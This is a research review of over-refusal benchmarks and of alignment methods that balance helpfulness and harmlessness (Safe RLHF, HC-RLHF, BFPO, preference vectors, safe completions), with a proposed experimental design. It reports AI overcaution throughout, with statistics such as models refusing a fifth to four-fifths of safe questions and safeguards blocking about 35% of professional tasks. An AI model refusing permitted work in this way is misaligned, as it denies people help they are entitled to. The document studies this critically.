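Researchers now often measure over-refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 OR-Bench prompts and 214 safe XSTest prompts, and sorts each response into direct answer, direct refusal or indirect refusal. Indirect refusals matter for policies trained on HH-RLHF, since "I don't understand the question" is effectively a refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* gives a recent result for a model that learned to answer dangerous requests with a fixed refusal. The model refused 76.0% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and 9.2% of the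 safe ones.

Large developers report both rates. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused 0% of sensitive but acceptable ones. With the system prompt of Anthropic's chat application, the rates were 99.53% and 0.34%. The large gain in harmlessness therefore came with a small rise in over-refusal, which a test on everyday questions would almost certainly have missed.

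The loss of helpfulness can be larger in specialised work. In July 2026, Anthropic tested four models on malicious coding requests and legitimate security tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 refused the largest share of malicious requests (92.4%) but helped with only 91.6% of the legitimate tasks. The other three refused 89% to 90% of the malicious requests and helped with more than 99.6% of the legitimate tasks.

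These win rates measure the models alone, but deployed products may also have separate filters that block requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long professional tasks in one benchmark because its safeguards flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. A claim about users' experience would have to account for such filters, although a test of a contrastive reward model would not.

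### A test that could settle the question

A better experiment would train two sets of policies that differ only in whether their reward models were trained with the contrastive loss. The reward models would have the same batch size, dropout and number of updates, and the policies would have the same KL penalty. Every policy would then answer three kinds of prompts: ordinary requests, harmful requests (including disguised ones), and safe requests that sound dangerous.

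The researchers would state their margins before seeing any results. Suppose they decide that a net loss of 3 points on ordinary prompts is the most they would accept. For one pair of policies, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of excluding such a loss is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (w + l − d²)/(d + 0.03)²

where d is now the true net win rate and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to an 80% chance. If half the comparisons are ties, as in Chen and colleagues' results, then w + l = 0.5 and the formula gives:

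| True net win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,400 |
| +5 points | 610 |
| +10 points | 230 |

If the new method were exactly as helpful as the old one, a test with 100 prompts would have only about a 6% chance of ruling out a 3-point drop in helpfulness. The published experiments could therefore be inconclusive even if the contrastive losses do not reduce helpfulness.

More prompts don't remove the noise from training, so the experiment also needs several seeds. Take ten pairs of policies, each pair with its own seed and its own 1,000 ordinary prompts. Sampling error gives each pair's net win rate a standard deviation of √(0.5/1,000), or 2.2 points. If training adds another 2 points, the total is √(2.2² + 2²) ≈ 3.0. The average over ten pairs then has a standard error of 0.95, and its 95% interval is

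mean ± 2.26 × 0.95 ≈ mean ± 2.1 points

The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because the researchers estimate the spread from only ten results. This design has about an 80% chance of excluding a 3-point loss if the true difference is zero. With five pairs, the multiplier rises to 2.776, the value used in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, and the margin of error rises to 3.7 points. Five pairs would not reach an 80% chance even with unlimited prompts. Ten pairs would also be too few if training noise exceeded 2 points, so a small pilot would be worthwhile.

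For harmful requests, the measure should be the share of responses that give real help with the harm, not a preference between two replies. Suppose the contrastive policy changes 8% of responses from harmful to harmless and 3% from harmless to harmful, which lowers the rate of harmful responses by 5 points. Comparing one pair of policies would require about 340 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting this drop. With 1,000 prompts per pair, disguised requests could be examined separately.

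For safe requests that sound dangerous, the policies are compared on refusal rate, again with a margin of 3 points. Comparing one pair takes about 870 prompts if the two policies treat 10% of them differently. With only XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the margin of error would be 3.9 points, too wide to exclude a 3-point rise even if the observed rates were identical. Adding the 962 OR-Bench prompts from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives 1,212, which is enough. The ten pairs would probably have to share these prompts, so the confidence interval should be calculated by resampling both the training runs and the prompts.

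The judges should answer narrow questions, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant recommend, such as whether a response contains usable instructions for the crime. On ordinary prompts, they should see each pair of responses in both orders. In that study, a panel of three models with opposing biases was more robust than most single judges, but it still favoured apologies. Researchers could therefore repeat the scoring with opening apologies removed, and have people check a sample from every set without knowing the source of each response.

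The method would pass only if, for the same policies, harmful answers became less common, the interval on ordinary prompts stayed above −3 points, and the interval for over-refusal stayed below +3 points. If harmful answers fell but over-refusal rose by 8 points, the contrastive loss would have made the assistant more cautious without making it better at recognising danger.

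## Comparison with methods that separate the two goals

A contrastive method that passed such a test would still give each response a single score for both goals. Other methods label helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and usually use a separate model or reward for each. This addresses the contradictory labels that arise when one reward model covers both goals, which sharper contrast does not remove. Training with separate signals has produced assistants that are both safer and more helpful than the models they started from. But it doesn't reliably prevent over-refusal, and some of the resulting assistants refuse a large share of safe questions.

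### How Safe RLHF works

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced the method that many later ones build on. Crowdworkers first mark each response as safe or unsafe, where safe means that it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, theft and self-harm. They then rank two responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, detailed advice should win the helpfulness ranking and a refusal the harmlessness ranking, but a single preference label would keep only one of these judgements.

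A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the ordinary ranking loss. A separate cost model learns to score harm. It also trains on pairs, but here the more harmful response should score higher, and the loss uses the safety labels too:

L = −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s_worse · C(worse)) − log σ(s_better · C(better))

C is the cost, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. Two unsafe responses with costs of 3 and 1 have a total loss of 0.49. If their costs were −1 and −3, the gap and the ranking part of the loss would be the same, but the total would be 4.49 because negative costs classify both responses as safe. The cost model can therefore learn that both responses are unsafe, which it could not learn from the ranking loss alone.

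The safety labels made a large difference. In the 2024 conference version, Dai and colleagues also trained a cost model without them. Its scores separated safe from unsafe responses with 55.4% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the model trained with the labels. It also ranked pairs less accurately, at 69.5% compared with 74.5%.

During reinforcement learning, the policy has to earn as much helpfulness reward as it can while keeping its average cost below a limit. PPO in effect maximises

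(R − λC)/(1 + λ)

where R is the helpfulness reward and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on harm. (It is unrelated to the scaling factor in the contrastive reward.) A made-up example shows how the weight changes which response scores higher:

| Response | R | C | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmful answer | 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 1 | −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

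The algorithm adjusts λ as training proceeds:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J

J is the average cost minus the limit, and α is a step size. In the first round, Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0, a starting λ of 1 and α = 0.01. If the average cost is 2, then

ln λ_new = 0 + 0.01 × 1 × 2 = 0.02

and λ rises from 1 to 1.020. An average cost of −2 would lower it to 0.980. Because each step is proportional to λ, the weight rises faster than it falls. At a constant average cost of 2 it doubles in about 26 updates, but at −2 it takes about 50 to halve.

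The limit applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to meet it, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. For example, nine refusals with a cost of −2 each and one dangerous answer with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies a limit of 0. The method also risks over-refusal, because as long as λ is positive, the policy increases its reward by lowering the cost of responses that are already safe. Dai and colleagues did not report how often their policies refused safe requests.

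### Results from separate labels

Workers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). In quality checks, the researchers agreed with at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones.

Dai and colleagues also trained a policy with ordinary PPO on the overall preferences, using the responses from their first round. The policy became notably more helpful than the SFT model, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This is good evidence that one overall label loses information about safety. But the experiment changed both the labels and the training objective, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

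Adjusting the weight seems to have helped too. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved results on one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable weight.

After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%. They summarised the head-to-head comparisons as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the gains correspond to these win rates against the SFT model:

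| Judge | Helpfulness gain | Implied win rate | Harmlessness gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +364 | 89% | +238 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | +245 | 80% | +268 | 82% |

The same policy improved on both goals, which RLCD did not show. But the SFT model is a weak baseline, and the three rounds included new red-teaming prompts and labels. The labels cost about $70,000, and each round took two weeks of annotation and a week of quality control. Only 70 of roughly 200 candidates passed the annotators' entry test. Some workers still found it hard to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so the researchers wrote guides for them.

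### HC-RLHF and its safety guarantee

Safe RLHF puts more weight on harm when the average cost is too high, but the finished policy may still exceed the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a statistical check and called the method HC-RLHF. It trains the policy against a stricter limit, with a margin that grows with the spread of the costs. It then tests the policy on n prompts kept out of training and calculates an upper bound:

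mean cost + t · (standard deviation / √n)

The multiplier t depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound exceeds the limit, HC-RLHF returns no model. Suppose the costs average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 4, the limit is 0 and the confidence level is 90%, so t is about 1.28. The policy passes with 1,000 prompts, where the bound is −0.04, but fails with 400, where the bound is +0.06, because the smaller sample gives too little evidence that the policy meets the limit.

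In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, no policy that passed the check exceeded the limit on a larger test set. The method was allowed to fail in 10% of trials, and at that rate only about 4% of 30-trial experiments would have no failures.

Chittepu and colleagues also compared the method with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The intervals use the same formula as those for the contrastive methods.

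| Test | Wins / ties / losses (%) | Net win rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55 / 15 / 30 | +25 (+7.6 to +42.4) |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 46 / 25 / 29 | +17 (+0.4 to +33.6) |
| Overall, 83 safety-related prompts | 27.7 / 55.4 / 16.9 | +10.8 (−3.3 to +25.0) |

The gain in helpfulness is surprising because a stricter limit can only narrow the choice of policies, so it shouldn't make the best available policy more helpful. Some other difference between the two training runs, or chance, probably explains it.

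A more serious problem with the guarantee is that Chittepu and colleagues left the safety labels out of the cost model's loss, both for HC-RLHF and for their Safe RLHF baseline. The zero point of the costs is then arbitrary, as it is for ordinary reward scores, so adding a constant to every cost could make a passing policy fail. The check can therefore show that the average cost is below zero, but not that the responses are safe. It also assumes that future users send the same mix of prompts.

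### BFPO: both goals in one supervised loss

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO), avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Like DPO, their method trains the policy directly on pairs. In each pair, one response is more helpful, and both have a safety label. The labels set a target g for how strongly the policy should favour the more helpful response:

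g = 1.5 · safe(more helpful) − 0.5 · safe(less helpful) − 0.5

where "safe" is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target g |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1.0 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 |

A negative target trains the policy to favour the *less* helpful response. This makes sense when both responses are unsafe, because the less helpful one probably does less damage. The loss is the squared difference between the policy's preference, measured relative to the SFT model, and g/τ, where τ is a small constant. Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss of this form has the same optimum as RLHF with a reward that multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term.

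They tested it on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They measured helpfulness by win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and harmlessness by the share of harmless responses to prompts meant to provoke harmful ones.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 11.0% | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| DPO, both datasets | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| IPO, both datasets | 13.2% | 89.8% |
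| BFPO, both datasets | 13.3% | 95.2% |

BFPO was far safer than DPO on the same mixture and only slightly less helpful. But IPO, an earlier method with a similar squared loss but the same target for every pair, achieved most of the same safety gain, scoring only 5.5 points below BFPO on harmlessness. BFPO's training batches also contained equal numbers of examples from the two datasets. When both this balancing and the final −0.5 in the target were removed, BFPO's harmlessness fell to 88.8%, just below IPO's, while its helpfulness rose to 15.6%. The new targets may therefore contribute more to helpfulness than to safety.

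### Preference vectors

The methods above fix the balance between the goals during training. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, set it afterwards. They use DPO to train four copies of the SFT model: a helpful one, a harmless one, and an opposite of each, trained with the preference labels reversed. Subtracting the weights of the unhelpful model from those of the helpful one gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and the same subtraction for harmlessness gives another. The final model is

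θ = θ_SFT + η_help · (θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful) + η_harm · (θ_harmless − θ_harmful)

where θ stands for a model's weights. A developer can change either η in seconds without retraining.

Liang and colleagues applied Safe RLHF, BFPO and Reward Soup to the same models and data. Reward Soup trains a PPO policy for each goal and averages the policies' weights. People ranked the four methods' responses. GPT-4o was also used to count how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama models refused harmless factual questions.

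| Method | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness | Refusals of safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 38.4% | 58.6% | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 31.8% | 55.0% | 21.2% |
| BFPO | 52.3% | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| Preference vectors | 77.5% | 52.2% | 10.1% |

Preference vectors were by far the most helpful method and nearly as harmless as the two safest. The human rankings covered at most 50 questions for each goal, so the small differences in harmlessness mean little. Safe RLHF's refusal rate is more informative. The method still refused about one in five safe questions, even though it uses separate labels for the two goals and an adjustable weight on harm.

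Refusals rose sharply when Liang and colleagues built the vectors from PPO policies instead of DPO ones:

| Base model | Refusals, DPO vectors | Refusals, PPO vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 16.4% | 70.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 10.1% | 69.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 26.3% | 82.5% |

The helpfulness reward model nevertheless scored the PPO versions of both Llama models higher. The larger model's score rose from 2.00 to 2.47 while its refusals increased sevenfold. Evidently, a separate helpfulness signal can fail to detect severe over-refusal.

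### Safe completions at OpenAI

OpenAI adopted a reward with two signals for GPT-5. Its earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that this approach was brittle. For example, o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic, but refused when the user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

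The new training judges the response instead of the user's intent. One reward model scores its safety s from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and the reward is h · s. A response can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful safe alternative. Some made-up scores for a borderline request:

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
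| Fairly detailed answer, mild violation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General guidance without dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Helpfulness cannot make up for a safety score of zero, and a bare refusal earns little reward. But a mild violation can earn more, so the formula could encourage small violations when the policy finds no good alternative.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about equally safe on the rest. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts, though its unsafe answers were generally less severe. These results are roughly what the formula would predict.

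Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. The scale explains part of the larger gain, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with concrete, useful alternatives can score 3. Yuan and colleagues also averaged helpfulness only over responses they had graded as safe, so the averages being compared cover different responses.

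Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Rated safe | More helpful (wins / losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe completions vs refusal training, same model | 90% vs 87% | 53% / 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking vs o3 | 90% vs 85% | 56% / 32% |

The sampling error on a net win rate from a test of this size is about 4 points, so it is unlikely to explain gains of 23 and 24 points. The comparison within one model is better evidence than the one between GPT-5 and o3, which differ in many other ways. However, the within-model comparison used refusal training as its baseline, not one reward model for both goals. It therefore supports rewarding safe help over rewarding correct refusals, but doesn't show how much having two signals helps.

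*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives instead of just refusing. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that over-refusal remains common, even in models that reason about a request before answering. The paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and refusals among open models of its class and size.

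The results for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, are less encouraging. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents on safety first, on helpfulness first, or on both at once. None of the agents learned strategies that were both safe and helpful, although the training data contained some.

### One signal or two

A contrastive reward model is simpler and needs fewer resources. Chen and colleagues needed no labels beyond those in HH-RLHF, and PPO needs only one reward model in memory. Developers don't have to choose a weight or limit for harm, but the mixture of training data still weights the two goals, and changing that weighting means retraining the reward model.

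With separate signals, a developer can see when the harm score (cost) has risen while helpfulness has stayed the same, and can adjust λ or η in response. Separate labels are expensive to collect, but this matters less now that Safe RLHF has released its labels. The experiments with HC-RLHF, BFPO and preference vectors all reused public data from the Safe RLHF group. A classifier can also supply the safety labels for BFPO, though the model would then be trained on the classifier's errors.

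The two approaches can also be combined. The cost model in Safe RLHF learns from pairs, so researchers could add a contrastive loss to it. They could also combine centred rewards for each goal, as Wang and colleagues did. If a developer can make only one improvement for harmlessness, adding a safety label to each response looks like the better choice, because rearranging the representations cannot recover that label from the preference alone.

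None of these studies compares a contrastive reward model with separate helpfulness and harmlessness signals on the same model and data. The test with overall preferences in *Safe RLHF* comes closest, but its single reward model used only the ranking loss. A proper comparison would need to test both one signal and two, each with and without the contrastive loss.

Win rates from different papers aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the opponent. SimCSE won 66% of comparisons on harmful prompts against standard PPO, while HC-RLHF won 46% on harmlessness against Safe RLHF. Against its own SFT model, the same HC-RLHF policy won 85%. The papers also use different base models, prompts, judges and rules for ties. For preference vectors, the win rate comes from a ranking of four methods, so replacing one of the other three could change it even if the model stayed the same.

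Even the safety ranking of two methods can differ between studies. Zhang and colleagues found BFPO safer than the released Safe RLHF model, with average safety scores of 77.2% for BFPO and 71.8% for Safe RLHF, but the Safe RLHF model started from an older language model. When Liang and colleagues trained both methods from the same starting models, people judged Safe RLHF's responses more harmless, with a win rate of 55.0% against 34.1% for BFPO.
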